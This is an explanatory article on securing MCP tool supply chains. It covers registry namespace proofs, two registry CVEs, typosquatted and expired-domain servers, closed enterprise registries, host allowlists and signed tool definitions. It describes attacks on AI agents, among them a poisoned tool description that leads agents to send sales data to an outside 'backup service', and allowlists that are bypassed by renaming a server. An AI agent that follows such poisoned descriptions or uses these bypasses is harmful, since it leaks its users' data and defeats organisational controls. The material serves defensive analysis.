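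The rule also has to use exactly the right name. Claude Code users can write hooks, small programs that run at certain points, such as before a tool call. Anthropic warns that a hook set to run for `mcp__database-tools__` never runs if the `database-tools` server comes from a plugin, because its tools' names begin with a longer prefix. Lists of allowed tools can fail similarly. According to *MCP Tool Naming*, Claude Code and Copilot silently ignore names they do not recognise, so an agent template meant for both must list each tool in both formats. If a list of allowed tools misspells a name, the user will probably notice that the tool is unavailable, but the same mistake in a blocking rule leaves the imitator's tool available while the user believes it is blocked.

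A rule based on a label cannot help if the label points to the wrong server. If `invoices` pointed to examp1e.com from the start, the rule would send every invoice there. Organisations that use Claude Code can write rules for addresses instead. This would also stop a repository from redirecting a familiar label to an address that isn't allowed. Somebody still has to know that example.com is the right address, and a registry that verifies publishers' names can help with that.

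## The official MCP Registry and proof of publisher names

Every server name in the official MCP Registry includes the publisher's domain or GitHub account. Publishers must prove they control that domain or account, so an imitator cannot list a server called `com.example/invoices` without taking control of example.com.

The official MCP Registry opened as a preview on 8 September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Its backers include Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and Pulse MCP, whose catalogue was one of those Li and Gao studied. In late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol project still called the registry a preview and warned that it might have to reset the data.

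Each entry in the registry is a short file named `server.json`, which gives the server's name, a description, the settings for starting it and its location, which is either a package in an index such as npm or the web address of a remote server. The registry does not store the software itself. Companies cannot list servers that only their own staff can reach, and the project advises them to run a private registry for those.

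### Names that contain an account or a domain

A server's name has two parts separated by a slash. The publisher has to prove a right to the first part, the namespace, and can choose the second freely. For example, the GitHub user alice can publish `io.github.alice/weather-server`, and the owner of example.com can publish `com.example/invoices`.

The registry writes the parts of a domain in reverse order, which makes one old trick easier to spot. Criminals often put a familiar name at the front of a longer address, as in `example.com.pay-invoices.net`, which belongs to the owner of pay-invoices.net. Reversed, this becomes `net.pay-invoices.com.example`, with the real owner's domain first.

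Publishers can prove control in four ways:

| Proof | What the publisher does | Names it allows |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub login | Enters a one-time code on GitHub's website | `io.github.alice/` and anything after it |
| GitHub Actions token | Publishes from an automated job in a GitHub repository | `io.github.` plus the name of the repository's owner |
| DNS record | Adds a public key to the domain's settings | `com.example/`, and names for subdomains, such as `com.example.billing/` |
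| File on the website | Puts a public key in a file at a fixed address on the site | `com.example/` only |

The `mcp-publisher` program handles all four. For the GitHub login, it prints a link and a code, and GitHub confirms which account entered the code. The registry never needs access to the user's repositories.

GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for automated jobs, such as testing and releasing a new version. While a job runs, GitHub can issue a short-lived signed token containing the repository owner's name, which the registry uses to determine the namespace. According to the Model Context Protocol project, developers who publish this way don't have to store a separate password or key. With the other methods, an automated job needs a stored secret that somebody could leak, as developers did when they posted GitHub tokens on mcp.so.

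The last two methods both rely on a public key but differ in who can use them. Adding a DNS record requires access to the domain's settings, which few people in a company have. Adding the file requires only control over what the website returns at one address, so a web agency or hosting company could probably publish under the client's name too. According to the project's README on pkg.go.dev, the file covers only the domain itself, while the DNS record also covers subdomains. This may be because more people are able to add the file.

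The registry fetches the file from its own machines and does not follow redirects. This causes trouble for some honest publishers, because many websites redirect visitors or block automated requests. But if it followed redirects, a site that forwards visitors to any address they ask for might appear to host an attacker's file.

### From a key pair to permission to publish

DNS, the domain name system, is the public directory that computers use to find the server behind a domain name. A domain's owner can also store short text notes there, called TXT records, which anyone can read. The company behind example.com would use one as follows:

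1. An employee generates a key pair. The private key can sign messages, and the public key lets others check the signatures.
2. The employee adds a TXT record to example.com. It contains the label `MCPv1`, the type of key and the public key.
3. The employee runs the login command with the domain name and the private key. `mcp-publisher` signs the current time and sends the signature to the registry. The private key stays with the company.
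4. The registry looks up the TXT records of example.com and tries the public keys it finds there.
5. If one of them matches the signature, the registry issues a token that permits publishing under `com.example/`.
6. The employee submits `server.json` with this token, and the registry accepts the name only if it falls within the permitted namespace.

Signing the time presumably prevents an eavesdropper from reusing an old signature. The token is also short-lived. In the GitHub version of this procedure, it expires after five minutes, so the publisher has to log in again for later releases.

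The record has to be on example.com itself. Publishers who put it under a special subdomain, as some email systems do with their keys, get an error. Old keys are a more serious problem because the registry tries every valid key in the domain's records. A former employee with an old private key could still publish until somebody deletes the matching record. The project recommends deleting unused records.

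No one at the registry judges whether the company is who it claims to be during these steps. The steps prove that the same party holds the private key and can edit the records of example.com, but not that this party sends invoices or is honest.

### The package has to name the entry

Control of a name does not give a publisher any right to other people's software. Without a second check, the imitator could list `com.examp1e/invoices` and point it to example.com's own npm package, to borrow the package's reputation. The registry therefore looks inside the package for the name of the entry. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* gives a different place for each kind:

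| Where the software is | What the registry checks |
|---|---|
| npm | A field called `mcpName` in the package's description file |
| PyPI or NuGet (for .NET) | A line with the server's name in the README, which may be in a hidden comment |
| Cargo (for the language Rust) | The same line, but visible, because the index removes comments |
| Docker Hub and similar services | A label in the container image, a ready-to-run bundle of a program and everything it needs |
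| MCPB file (a packaged server for download) on GitHub or GitLab | The address contains "mcp" and the entry includes a fingerprint of the file |

If the `mcpName` field in the genuine package is `com.example/invoices`, a registry entry called `com.examp1e/invoices` cannot use that package, and the imitator cannot edit it. But the imitator can copy the code, change the `mcpName` field and publish the result as a new npm package, which passes the registry's check because the imitator controls it.

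The check should also catch some honest mistakes. If example.com listed a package name that nobody had registered, like the names in the faulty llms.txt files, the registry would find no package and refuse the entry. The check would not help if an attacker had already registered the name and added `com.example/invoices` to the package.

The last row of the table is weaker than the others. A link that contains "mcp" does not show who made the file. The registry also leaves it to the host application to compare the fingerprint with the file before installation. That comparison would reveal changes made to the file after the entry appeared. It would not show who made the file, because the publisher supplies the fingerprint and anyone could calculate the correct one for somebody else's file.

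A remote server has no package to inspect. The Model Context Protocol project lets publishers list one by its public address alone. According to the software company StackOne, if the name is based on a domain, the address must be on that domain or a subdomain. For example, `com.example/invoices` could point to an address at example.com but not at examp1e.com. This is a stronger link than a line in a README because the entry's name shows where the calls will go.

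All of these checks happen when someone publishes an entry. Afterwards, nobody can change the details of that version, and an update needs a new version number. In some cases, though, the software behind the entry can still change. A container image's owner can move a tag such as `1.0.0` to different contents, unless the entry identifies the image by its fingerprint, which the registry allows but does not require. The operator of a remote server can change it at any time, and none of these checks cover the tool definitions that the server sends. Signatures on tool definitions are meant to close that gap.

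### Publishing in an organisation's name

GitHub organisations are shared accounts for companies and projects, and a large one may have thousands of members. The registry used to let any member publish under the organisation's name. An intern, or an attacker with an intern's password, could have listed a new server under `io.github.<company>` or published a new version of an existing server.

The registry now grants these names only to the organisation's owners. As a result, even owners can publish only under a personal name if they use the interactive login, because its GitHub token cannot read their memberships. To publish for the organisation, they have to use GitHub Actions or create an access token that can read their role. If the token lacks that permission, they still get their personal namespace, but the registry doesn't explain why they can't publish for the organisation.

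The restriction may also be looser for GitHub Actions. When security researchers examined the registry's code in 2026, it granted the right to publish based on who owned the repository, without checking who had started the job. If that is still so, a member who can edit the automated jobs in one of an organisation's repositories can publish under the organisation's name without being one of its owners. A company that wants to prevent this would have to control who can edit those jobs.

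### A GitHub token that worked at every registry

The registry's code is open, and there can be several copies of it running, for example one for testing. The flaw known as CVE-2026-44428 allowed the operator of one copy to publish on another in a developer's name. (CVE numbers identify publicly known security flaws.)

The audience field in a GitHub Actions token identifies the service the token is for. `mcp-publisher` always requested a token with the audience `mcp-registry`, whichever registry the developer had chosen, and every copy of the registry accepted that value. So if a developer published to an attacker's registry, the attacker received a token that the official registry would also accept. Until the token expired, the attacker could exchange it for permission to publish under the developer's `io.github` name.

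This would also have defeated the package check, because the attacker could put the developer's server name into their own package, and the two names the registry compares would match.

OSV's *GHSA-95c3-6vvw-4mrq* (2026), an entry in a public database of security flaws, rates the severity as low, at 2.1 out of 10. The score reflects that the attack works only under certain conditions and requires the victim to first publish from GitHub Actions to another registry. It also reflects an assumption that the attack would do limited damage to the accuracy of the data and would not expose secrets or interrupt service. ReleaseAlert's *CVE-2026-44428* lists a medium score of 4.7 under an older version of the scoring system.

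A low likelihood rating seems fair, since most developers probably never publish to a second registry. But a successful attacker would have gained the use of someone else's verified name, which is what the registry is supposed to protect. Version 1.7.6 of the registry's software fixed the flaw. The advisory had recommended giving each registry its own token audience, so that a token intended for one registry would not work at another.

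### A container check that switched itself off

The second flaw, CVE-2026-45781, concerned the labels in container images. The registry requested these labels from the service that hosts the image without logging in, and Docker Hub limits such anonymous requests to 100 every six hours from one IP address. Once the registry reached this limit, Docker Hub refused further requests, and the registry accepted new entries without checking their labels.

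The developers did this on purpose, and wrote in a code comment that they preferred convenience for publishers over strict checks at busy times. For npm, PyPI and the other package types, the registry rejected an entry if it could not complete the check.

An attacker could deliberately use up the allowance and then list somebody else's image under their own name. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) notes that Docker Hub often refuses requests from busy addresses, so the check would also have lapsed unnoticed during ordinary traffic, even without an attacker.

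GCVE's *GHSA-2V5F-5R6W-P67R* (2026) records a disagreement about the flaw's severity between Ryan Vonbrubeck, who reported it, and the registry's maintainer. Vonbrubeck rated it medium because the label was the only proof of ownership for images and an attacker could easily switch off the check. A host may also show the image's name beside the publisher's, which makes it look as if a well-known company had made the entry. The maintainer settled on low, 3.5 out of 10, because the attacker could still publish only under their own name and anyone who installed the image would get the real company's unaltered software.

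The second reason may be too reassuring, because the attacker also writes the registry entry's settings for starting the program. In some programs, a setting controls the address that data is sent to, so even genuine software might send its data to the attacker. Whether this would work depends on the program and on how much of the entry the host uses. Vonbrubeck's test did not cover it. He ran the registry's code on his own computer with a simulated image service and did not try the attack on the live registry.

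The first reason is stronger. The flaw never let anyone use `com.example/`, so a user who checked the full name would have noticed the wrong publisher. In that respect it was less dangerous than the reusable token. Its score is higher, but the two scores come from different versions of the scoring system and are not directly comparable. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) lists version 1.7.9 as the first fixed version.

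### The imitator proves control of examp1e.com

With all these checks working, the imitator still has several ways to get listed:

| What the imitator tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Publish `com.example/invoices` | The registry refuses, because the imitator cannot edit example.com's records or website |
| Publish `com.examp1e/invoices` with example.com's npm package | The registry refuses, because the package names a different entry |
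| Publish `com.examp1e/invoices` with a copy of the package | The registry accepts |
| Publish `com.examp1e/invoices` with a remote server at examp1e.com | The registry accepts |
| Open a GitHub account called `example-invoices` and publish under it | The registry accepts, if the account name is free |

An imitator can complete the DNS procedure for examp1e.com exactly as the real company does for example.com, and the proof is valid because the imitator owns that domain. UpGuard, a security company, points out that a squatter needs to be able to create something on a platform where people look for tools. On the MCP Registry, that takes a cheap domain or a free GitHub account.

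The publisher also supplies the entry's title, description and icons, so a user who looks only at these is no better protected than in any other catalogue.

The Naveenkm007 account from the FakeGit campaign would have passed in the same way. Its owner could have logged in to GitHub and published as `io.github.naveenkm007`, because the extra zero is part of a real account name. The campaign would have had to change its usual method, a download button in a README, because a registry entry must point to a supported package or a public server. But Island's later investigation found malware in npm packages, which the registry supports.

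The name is therefore useful mainly to users who already know the right one. If example.com's documentation gives the name `com.example/invoices`, users can compare it with the registry entry letter by letter. A user who only searches for "invoices" could find two publishers, `com.example` and `com.examp1e`, with equally valid proof. Even a correctly spelled name can mislead, because a different company may own example.net and publish as `net.example/invoices` in good faith.

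The registry's rules allow some imitations to be removed after publication. Under the Model Context Protocol project's terms of service, publishers may not falsely suggest a connection with another company or list the same server repeatedly under different names. The registry's maintainers also remove malware and spam, but they keep servers that do the same thing as others. They advise users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". An imitation could therefore stay listed until somebody recognises and reports it, and the first users may have installed it by then.

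### When a domain expires

Suppose the invoicing company closes and stops paying for example.com. Once the domain becomes available, the imitator can register it, add a TXT record with a new key and log in to the registry. The proof succeeds because it shows who controls the domain that day, regardless of who published the earlier entries. The imitator can then release a new version of `com.example/invoices`, a name that users may have relied on for years.

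The package check would probably not stop this. The old company still owns the old npm package, but the imitator can point the new version to their own package and write the right server name into it. Reclaimed GitHub accounts create the same problem for names that start with `io.github`.

Existing users of a remote server are at risk even sooner. Their settings contain an address at example.com, so their calls go to the imitator as soon as it runs a server there, even without a new registry entry. The old company would struggle to warn them through the registry because it can no longer prove control of the domain. Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* stated in May 2026 that publishers could not withdraw a server once it was listed.

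An attacker may not have to wait for the whole domain to expire, because companies often forget to delete subdomains after a project ends. If `billing.example.com` still points to an abandoned address at a hosting service, an attacker who claims that address controls what the subdomain serves. They could then place the proof file there and would probably get permission to publish as `com.example.billing/`. A user who had learned to check for `com.example` would have good reason to trust this name, since it starts with the company's real domain and contains no misspelling.

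A catalogue could detect some of these takeovers by comparing dates. The public record of a domain normally shows when its current registration began. If `com.example/invoices` first appeared in 2025 but the registration of example.com dates from 2027, the domain lapsed and someone, perhaps a stranger, registered it again. This check would miss a domain that was sold, since a sale usually leaves the registration date unchanged. A catalogue could also save the public key from the TXT record and review the next release by hand if the key changes. Honest companies replace their keys too, so this would cause some false alarms.

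The company can best protect itself by renewing the domain for as long as anyone might use the server, and by deleting the DNS records of subdomains it no longer uses.

### Millions of entries for 1,691 packages

*The State of MCP Registries*, by the security company SafeDep, reports that the official registry held 1,691 different packages and about 64.7 million server entries, an average of roughly 38,000 per package. SafeDep blames automated jobs that publish a new entry every time they run, often for a server that has barely changed.

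The larger figure is hard to believe. SafeDep doesn't explain how it counted, but an example entry in the article dates from 10 December 2025. If the count is from the same time, the registry would have had to accept about 700,000 entries a day since its launch. A fault in the data collection script seems at least as likely. SafeDep also says that publishers can submit the same version repeatedly, but the registry's documentation requires a new version number for each update.

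The 1,691 packages are a more plausible measure of the registry's size at the time, although this count excludes remote servers that have no package. Li and Gao's study included 67,057 servers, so most servers were probably still outside the official registry, and a server's absence from it did not suggest that the server was fake.

These duplicates are mostly harmless because they share a publisher and a name. The registry marks the latest version of each server, so a catalogue can hide the rest. But the duplicates make imitations harder to find in the data. SafeDep correctly warns that typosquatting is still possible despite the proofs of control, as `com.examp1e` shows, but it does not report how many such names it found. It sells security tools and recommends a registry of vetted servers as the remedy.

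### What catalogues do with the verified name

Most users will never see the official registry, because the Model Context Protocol project intends it for other catalogues. These catalogues copy its data, for example once an hour, and present it to people and host applications. The project describes the data as "deliberately unopinionated", meaning that the registry does not rank servers or recommend one over another. Catalogues can add ratings, download numbers and security scan results.

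This division of work makes sense because a small group of volunteers and company employees could not review every server, and ranking servers would make the official registry a target for publishers seeking a higher rank. A bank and a hobby programmer also need different selections of servers. The registry's maintainers also leave the search for malicious code to others. One of them, Antanavicius, told the security company Socket that they would start by relying on package indexes for this and postpone measures against tool poisoning to a later version.

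The package indexes scan code for malware, but a well-made imitation may contain none. The catalogues are better placed to notice when two publishers offer the same tool under similar names. They could show a warning beside `com.examp1e/invoices` or rank it below a server with thousands of established users, though the registry doesn't require them to do either.

A catalogue that shows only the title "Example Invoices" and a logo also removes the protection that the registry provides. Users cannot see the difference between `com.example` and `com.examp1e`, so they are back to comparing descriptions. If a catalogue mixes registry entries with projects collected from GitHub, visitors also cannot tell which names have been verified. A "verified" badge would have to appear with the domain that the publisher proved it controls, because both invoice servers would qualify for the badge.

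When the registry's maintainers remove a server, they normally change its status to "deleted" but leave its details available to catalogues. The Model Context Protocol project recommends that catalogues keep this status up to date and suggests that they may want to drop deleted servers. A catalogue that copied an entry and never checked it again would keep offering the server even if it had been removed for containing malware.

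Even when a user picks `com.example/invoices` from a catalogue that displays the full name, the host may save the server under the short label `invoices`. The host could instead store the full name and show it whenever it asks the user to approve a call.

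## An administrator-controlled registry for tools and agents

In the official registry, an imitator can publish under any domain it owns, such as examp1e.com. A company can prevent this in its own registry by letting only administrators create entries. In an April 2025 paper on tool squatting, Narajala and colleagues proposed such a registry for companies that run many agents. They call the design zero trust, meaning that the system trusts no agent or tool in advance and checks every request.

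### Five services

The design has five parts, and it registers agents as well as tools.

| Service | What it does | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool registry | Stores each approved tool's description, address, version, dependencies and trust score | Holds one entry for `send_invoice`, with an address at example.com |
| Agent registry | Stores each approved agent's identity, roles and list of possible tools | Holds the company's billing agent, with `send_invoice` on its list |
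| Access control | Applies policies on which agents may use which tools | Lets the billing agent send invoices during office hours |
| Credential management | Issues short-lived credentials and revokes them | Gives the billing agent a credential for `send_invoice` only |
| Monitoring | Logs registrations, searches and requests | Records who asked to send an invoice and when |

When an administrator registers an agent, the agent receives an initial credential, such as an API key or a signed token containing its ID, which it then uses to identify itself to the registry. The paper sets no lifetime for this credential, and anyone who stole it could request short-lived credentials in the agent's name.

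### One request, from the agent to the tool

Suppose the billing agent wants to send an invoice:

1. The agent sends its token to the registry and asks to run `send_invoice`.
2. The registry checks the token and reads the agent's ID from it.
3. It confirms that the agent is still registered and has `send_invoice` on its list.
4. The access control service finds the policies that apply to this agent, its roles and this tool.
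5. It checks the policies' conditions, including whether the tool's trust score is high enough.
6. If the request passes, the credential service issues a short-lived credential for this tool and operation.
7. The agent calls the tool at example.com with the credential.
8. The credential expires, unless the registry revokes it earlier.

The monitoring service logs every step. In the paper's sample policy, analysts and one named agent may use a text summarizer up to 1,000 times a day during set hours.

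A short-lived credential limits the damage from theft because it soon expires and works for only one tool. The user who pasted a permanent API key into the fake server's settings had no such protection. But one of the paper's two examples of a short-lived credential is an API key fetched from a secure store, and an ordinary API key doesn't expire just because a registry handed it out. The tool's operator has to support temporary keys, and Narajala and colleagues acknowledge that this support varies.

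In step 7, the agent also contacts the tool directly rather than through the registry. An agent with normal internet access could just as easily contact examp1e.com, which needs no credential from the registry. The paper says MCP clients "can verify" a server against the registry, but nothing forces them to. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) also recommends private registries, but goes further and recommends that companies block direct installation from npm, PyPI and public catalogues.

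### What closed registration removes

An imitator without administrator rights cannot create an entry, so an agent that searches only this registry finds example.com's tool and no other. The administrator can check the address once, carefully, instead of leaving it to every user. But if the administrator types examp1e.com by mistake, every billing agent in the company will use the fake.

The paper treats registration itself as the main verification and suggests automated checks of the tool's address as a supplement. If these checks only test whether a server responds, a lookalike domain such as examp1e.com will pass. The paper's deployment suggestions also include checking who owns the tool, which an administrator could do using the official registry's verified names.

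Agents must also identify themselves before they search, and the results include only tools that their policies might let them use. The billing agent sees `send_invoice`, but an agent that scans code does not. If the company has approved only one invoicing tool, the model has no other to choose. If somebody does register a fake tool, fewer agents find it.

The paper is less clear about what happens if the currency converter later adds its own `send_invoice`. It describes registering both single tools and MCP servers "representing tools". If one entry covers the whole server and the host loads everything the server offers, the new tool reaches the model. To prevent this, the host would have to load only tools with their own entries.

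### The poisoned description and the rogue administrator

Narajala and colleagues describe two attacks in detail, and the registry deals much better with the poisoned sales-data tool than with the rogue administrator.

In the sales-data case, an insider changes the tool's description so that agents also send the data to an outside "backup service". The paper attributes this to the lack of a verified source for descriptions. The registry provides one, since only administrators can change its copy. But the host normally requests the tool list from the server, so the model would read the insider's version unless the host compared it with the registry's copy. In a variant of the attack, the insider also changes the tool's code so that the tool sends the data itself. The insider could then leave the description unchanged, and comparing descriptions would not reveal the attack.

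The access rules are a partial second defence. The backup service has no entry, so the agent cannot get a credential for it. But the attacker runs that service and can accept data without a credential, so the company would also have to block the connection on its network.

In the other attack, a rogue administrator registers SecureCodeAnalyzerV2, a fake vulnerability scanner that plants backdoors. The administrator can register the server, add it to the agents' lists and write a policy that permits it. The registry then approves every later request for the server and issues valid credentials. The paper's limitations section includes the assumption that "we always have a trusted administrator." That assumption excludes this attack, so the basic design has no defence against one of the two attacks that the paper uses to justify it.

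Two-person approval would help, but the paper makes it one of three options for approving new tools and agents, alongside the company's application security process and some form of automation. A company could therefore follow the design without a second person's approval, and the registration steps involve only one administrator.

If the company required two people's approval, the rogue administrator would have to recruit or deceive a colleague. The colleague might ask who runs the server and why a scanner meant to read code needs full access to every repository. But a colleague who looked only at the name and description would see a plausible security tool and might approve it.

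The rule would also have to cover changes to policies, addresses and agents' tool lists. Otherwise, the administrator could get approval for a scanner with access to one unimportant repository and later extend its access without approval. The software would also have to enforce the rule, because someone who can write directly to the database could bypass approval. The logs could expose the attack afterwards, provided the administrator cannot edit them and someone else reads them.

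### A trust score without a formula

The registry gives each tool a trust score, for example from 0 to 100. An agent can exclude tools below a chosen score from its search, and a policy can refuse access to them. The score depends on whether the tool's version is current, how serious the known flaws in its dependencies are, how well the vendor has fixed flaws in the past, and whether attackers appear to be exploiting the tool.

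The paper's sample entry lists a score of 92 for the text summarizer, but there is no way to calculate it. Narajala and colleagues include the "implementation" of a measurable score among their contributions, although they leave the algorithm and weights to future work. An administrator therefore cannot tell whether a policy should require a score of 60 or 90.

Even with a formula, the score would mainly measure how well a tool is maintained. An imitator who copies example.com's package copies its dependencies too, so the two tools would differ mostly in their vendors' histories. SecureCodeAnalyzerV2 could score well by using the newest version of every library, because vulnerability databases would not yet list its backdoor. A genuine tool with one outdated library might score lower.

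The score also doesn't reflect changes in what a tool returns. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers eleven times over eleven weeks, without changing the installed versions. Seven of the tools began to give different responses. An online service behind a tool can change for ordinary reasons, so the different responses don't necessarily mean that anyone had tampered with the tools. But an administrator who had approved them at the start would not have learned of the changes from the version numbers.

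Chen and colleagues propose recording a tool's responses to a set of test inputs when the company approves it. Before an agent uses the tool, the system repeats a secret selection of those inputs and rejects the tool if the responses differ too much. In one test with an agent, 9 of 16 tasks received corrupted data, down from 15 without the check. Two altered tools always passed because none of the recorded inputs triggered the change. A tool that returned the right answers while secretly copying the data would also pass. The method suits a search tool better than `send_invoice`, because each test might send a real invoice.

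Narajala and colleagues report no measured detection or prevention rates. They outline a possible implementation with common web software and leave simulated attacks by outsiders and insiders to future work. By design, a stranger cannot write to the registry, but only tests could show how often administrators approve a convincing fake or how often agents reach tools without going through the registry.

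### Approved lists in current host applications

Several host applications now let a company enforce an allowlist of approved MCP servers. These allowlists serve the same purpose as closed registration, but they apply when the host loads a server, a step the paper leaves open. Their entries contain no trust scores and mostly approve whole servers rather than individual tools. The most important detail is what an entry identifies, because users can often choose a server's label themselves.

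GitHub's first version for Copilot, its programming assistant, had this weakness. In September 2025, GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025) introduced private registries and a "Registry only" mode, which blocks servers that the company has not listed. The mode checked local servers only by ID. GitHub called this a known limitation and promised to check commands and arguments from October. But when the mode reached the stable version of VS Code in November, it still checked only the names of local servers, according to GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025).

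GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* now describes the mode as matching on name or ID only, and warns that users can bypass it by editing their configuration files. The company recommends a different method, which it announced in GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) that August. Administrators list servers by web address, start command or name in a settings file that users cannot override. Other hosts have similar controls:

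| Host application and control | What it matches | Does renaming a server locally get past it? |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, "Registry only" | Name or ID | Yes |
| GitHub Copilot, managed settings | Address, exact command or name | Only if the list relies on names |
| Claude Code, allowlist | Address, exact command or name | Only if the list relies on names |
| Codex, allowlist | Name together with address or command | No |
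| Cline, allowlist for local servers | Name | Yes |

Suppose a developer adds the server at examp1e.com and labels it `invoices`. An allowlist that contains only the name `invoices` lets the server run, while one that contains only the URL pattern `https://example.com/*` blocks it under any label. Anthropic and GitHub both warn that matching on names is "not a security control".

In Claude Code, once the allowlist contains one address entry, every remote server must match a listed address, and once it contains one command entry, every local server must match a listed command. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* describes the same rule for VS Code. If a company lists remote servers by address but local servers only by name, a developer can still run any local program under an approved name.

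OpenAI's *Managed configuration* requires both a server's name and its address or command to match. Its sample entry for a local server gives only a program's name, without arguments. An administrator approving a package that starts through npx should therefore test whether the entry would also admit other packages.

Cline's *MCP Server Controls* checks a local server only by its name in the user's own configuration, so an imitator's program can run as `github` if the allowlist includes `github`. Cline offers a stronger option for remote servers, where the company can supply the servers and their addresses itself and stop users from adding others.

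### What an exact match leaves open

An address entry ties the approval to example.com but doesn't specify what the server does. Keeping the entry narrow also helps, because if an administrator approved every subdomain of a shared hosting service, any customer of that service could run an approved server.

A command can match an approved one exactly and still start different software. The sample in GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* approves `npx @playwright/mcp@latest`, so an attacker who took over the package could release a malicious version without changing the command. Naming a fixed version would prevent that. Claude Code also ignores a server's environment variables when it compares commands, and Anthropic notes that some of these variables change what the Node.js program loads at startup.

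By default, Claude Code combines the company's allowlist with the user's own, so a developer could approve examp1e.com privately. Administrators can prevent this by turning on a separate setting. Copilot requires every applicable list to permit a server, so another list cannot add to what the company allows.

Claude Code's strictest option, the `managed-mcp.json` file, gives users a fixed set of servers and stops them from adding others. It comes closest to the paper's closed registration, but does not cover a few built-in servers and connectors supplied by the desktop app.

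Other gaps depend on where the agent runs. Copilot's allowlist does not cover servers that a repository defines in custom agent profiles for cloud sessions, though the company can block their addresses with a firewall. In VS Code, Claude and Codex sessions cannot enforce Copilot's managed settings, so Microsoft turns these sessions off by default when those settings apply. Administrators can allow them again.

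The fake Databricks server from the FakeGit campaign ran outside the host, so an allowlist wouldn't have stopped it. To block it, a company would also have to restrict which programs its employees can run.

These lists also have administrators, and a rogue one could add examp1e.com. Under GitHub's instructions, the administrator saves the settings file in a private repository, so a company can use GitHub's review rules to require a second person's approval for each change. The company then has the two-person review from the paper without new software, as long as no administrator can switch those rules off alone.

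### Delay, outages and tools nobody has approved

Every new tool has to wait for approval. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* recommends that a company review a server's code and dependencies, scan it for malware and exposed passwords, and check its licence and data handling before listing it. Cline suggests that small teams review their allowlists quarterly and medium-sized teams monthly. If a company added servers only at these reviews, a developer could wait for weeks.

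Narajala and colleagues acknowledge that administrators may become a bottleneck and that the security checks slow down each request, but they do not measure either delay. *MCP-Guard* (2025), a competing proposal, makes the same criticism and scans traffic for suspicious patterns instead of keeping a registry. This avoids the wait for approval, but like other scanners it would miss a word-for-word copy of a legitimate tool's description.

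GitHub lets a company delegate tool approval so that a team can keep its own allowlist. The team gets its tools sooner, but more people can then approve a fake tool.

If a central registry goes down, agents cannot obtain new credentials, and their tools stop working as the old ones expire. Host applications respond differently when they cannot download a policy. Administrators can make VS Code block Copilot's features until it has downloaded the latest settings, so a network fault could leave everyone without Copilot. Codex, by contrast, starts without the rules from OpenAI's servers if it cannot download them and has no valid saved copy. People can then keep working during an outage, but the allowlist may be gone without anyone noticing. A company can avoid this by installing the rules on each computer, but GitHub warns that its own policy does not restrict computers that never receive the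 file.

Removing a server takes time as well. Copilot normally refreshes its settings every hour, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), so a server that the company has just blocked may remain usable until the next refresh. In the paper's design, deactivating a tool immediately invalidates its credentials. This works only if a server checks with the registry that a credential is still valid. A server that checks only the signature and expiry date will accept the old credential until that date.

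The greatest drawback is probably that agents can no longer find new tools for themselves. This hardly matters for a billing agent, but a research agent that needs an unusual database might have to give up or ask a person, even if a suitable server exists. Users may also look for tools outside the registry, especially if they don't know about the restriction. In Claude Code, a blocked server can disappear without explanation. A developer who thinks the genuine tool is broken may then search the web for a replacement, which is how people found the FakeGit copies. Anthropic advises administrators to tell users in advance which servers they will block.

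## Signed tool definitions and the ETDI proposal

After a company approves a server's address, the server can still rewrite a tool's description, add an input or offer a new tool without changing its own name or address. Bhatt and colleagues proposed the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) in June 2025 to make such changes visible. The tool's provider signs its definition, and the host application checks the signature before showing the tool to the user or the model.

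The provider signs the tool definition using a key pair, as the DNS login to the official MCP Registry also does. A valid signature shows that the definition has not changed since the provider signed it. In ETDI, the signed definition contains the tool's name and description, the schemas for its inputs and outputs, a version number and the permissions it needs, such as internet access. It can also include a fingerprint of the specification of the web service behind the tool.

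### From a signed definition to an approval

Bhatt and colleagues describe the check in pseudocode. It starts with two inputs, the tool definition and the provider's public key:

1. The host checks the signature with the public key. If the signature is invalid, it rejects the tool.
2. The host looks for the tool's ID among the tools the user has already approved.
3. If the ID is new, the host asks the user to approve the tool.
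4. If the ID and version are both known, the host compares a fingerprint of the definition with the stored one. If they differ, it logs possible tampering and asks the user again.
5. If the version is newer than the approved one, the host asks the user to approve the new version.
6. If the version is older, the host logs a warning. Bhatt and colleagues leave it to each host's policy whether to allow the tool.
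7. Unless the user has refused, the host stores the tool's ID, version, fingerprint and permissions, and accepts the tool.

The fourth step matters only if the person who changed the definition also has the private key, because anyone else would fail at the first step. An honest provider would have raised the version number, so a cautious host could refuse the tool outright at that step.

The sixth step of the pseudocode logs a warning about an older version but doesn't reject it, so the older version replaces the newer one in the host's records. Someone who broke into example.com's server without getting the private key could use this to bring back an old definition, which still has a valid signature. Blocking older versions by default would prevent this.

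### An identity provider that vouches for the tool

Hosts would need a public key for every provider, which could mean thousands of keys. Bhatt and colleagues therefore also propose a variant based on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one service limited access to another. In this variant, an identity provider, a service that manages logins and access rights, vouches for the tools. Their design document, *Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI)*, describes the procedure:

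1. The invoicing company registers with the identity provider.
2. The identity provider checks who the company is and issues a signed token for `send_invoice`. The token names the company, the tool, its version and its permissions.
3. The company's server sends this token to the host along with the tool.
4. The host checks the token, compares the version and permissions with those the user approved, and asks again if they have changed.

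Hosts then need only the keys of the identity providers they trust. The identity provider can also revoke a token if somebody steals the company's credentials or the tool turns out to be malicious.

In the design document's example, a malicious server requests a token for a tool it imitates, and the identity provider refuses because the server is not authorised. The document doesn't explain how the identity provider would determine who owns a tool. If examp1e.com registers under its own name and requests a token for its own `send_invoice`, the identity provider has no obvious reason to refuse. It would need a rule about lookalike names or some information about the invoicing business.

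A diagram in the same document also shows the identity provider detecting that a tool's behaviour has changed under an old token. According to the text, this works only if the host or the identity provider can compare what the tool does with the permissions in the token. An identity provider normally handles logins and tokens and does not observe the tool running. The comparison could also miss an attack. An invoicing tool needs permission to send invoices over the internet, so sending a copy to someone else might not exceed its permissions.

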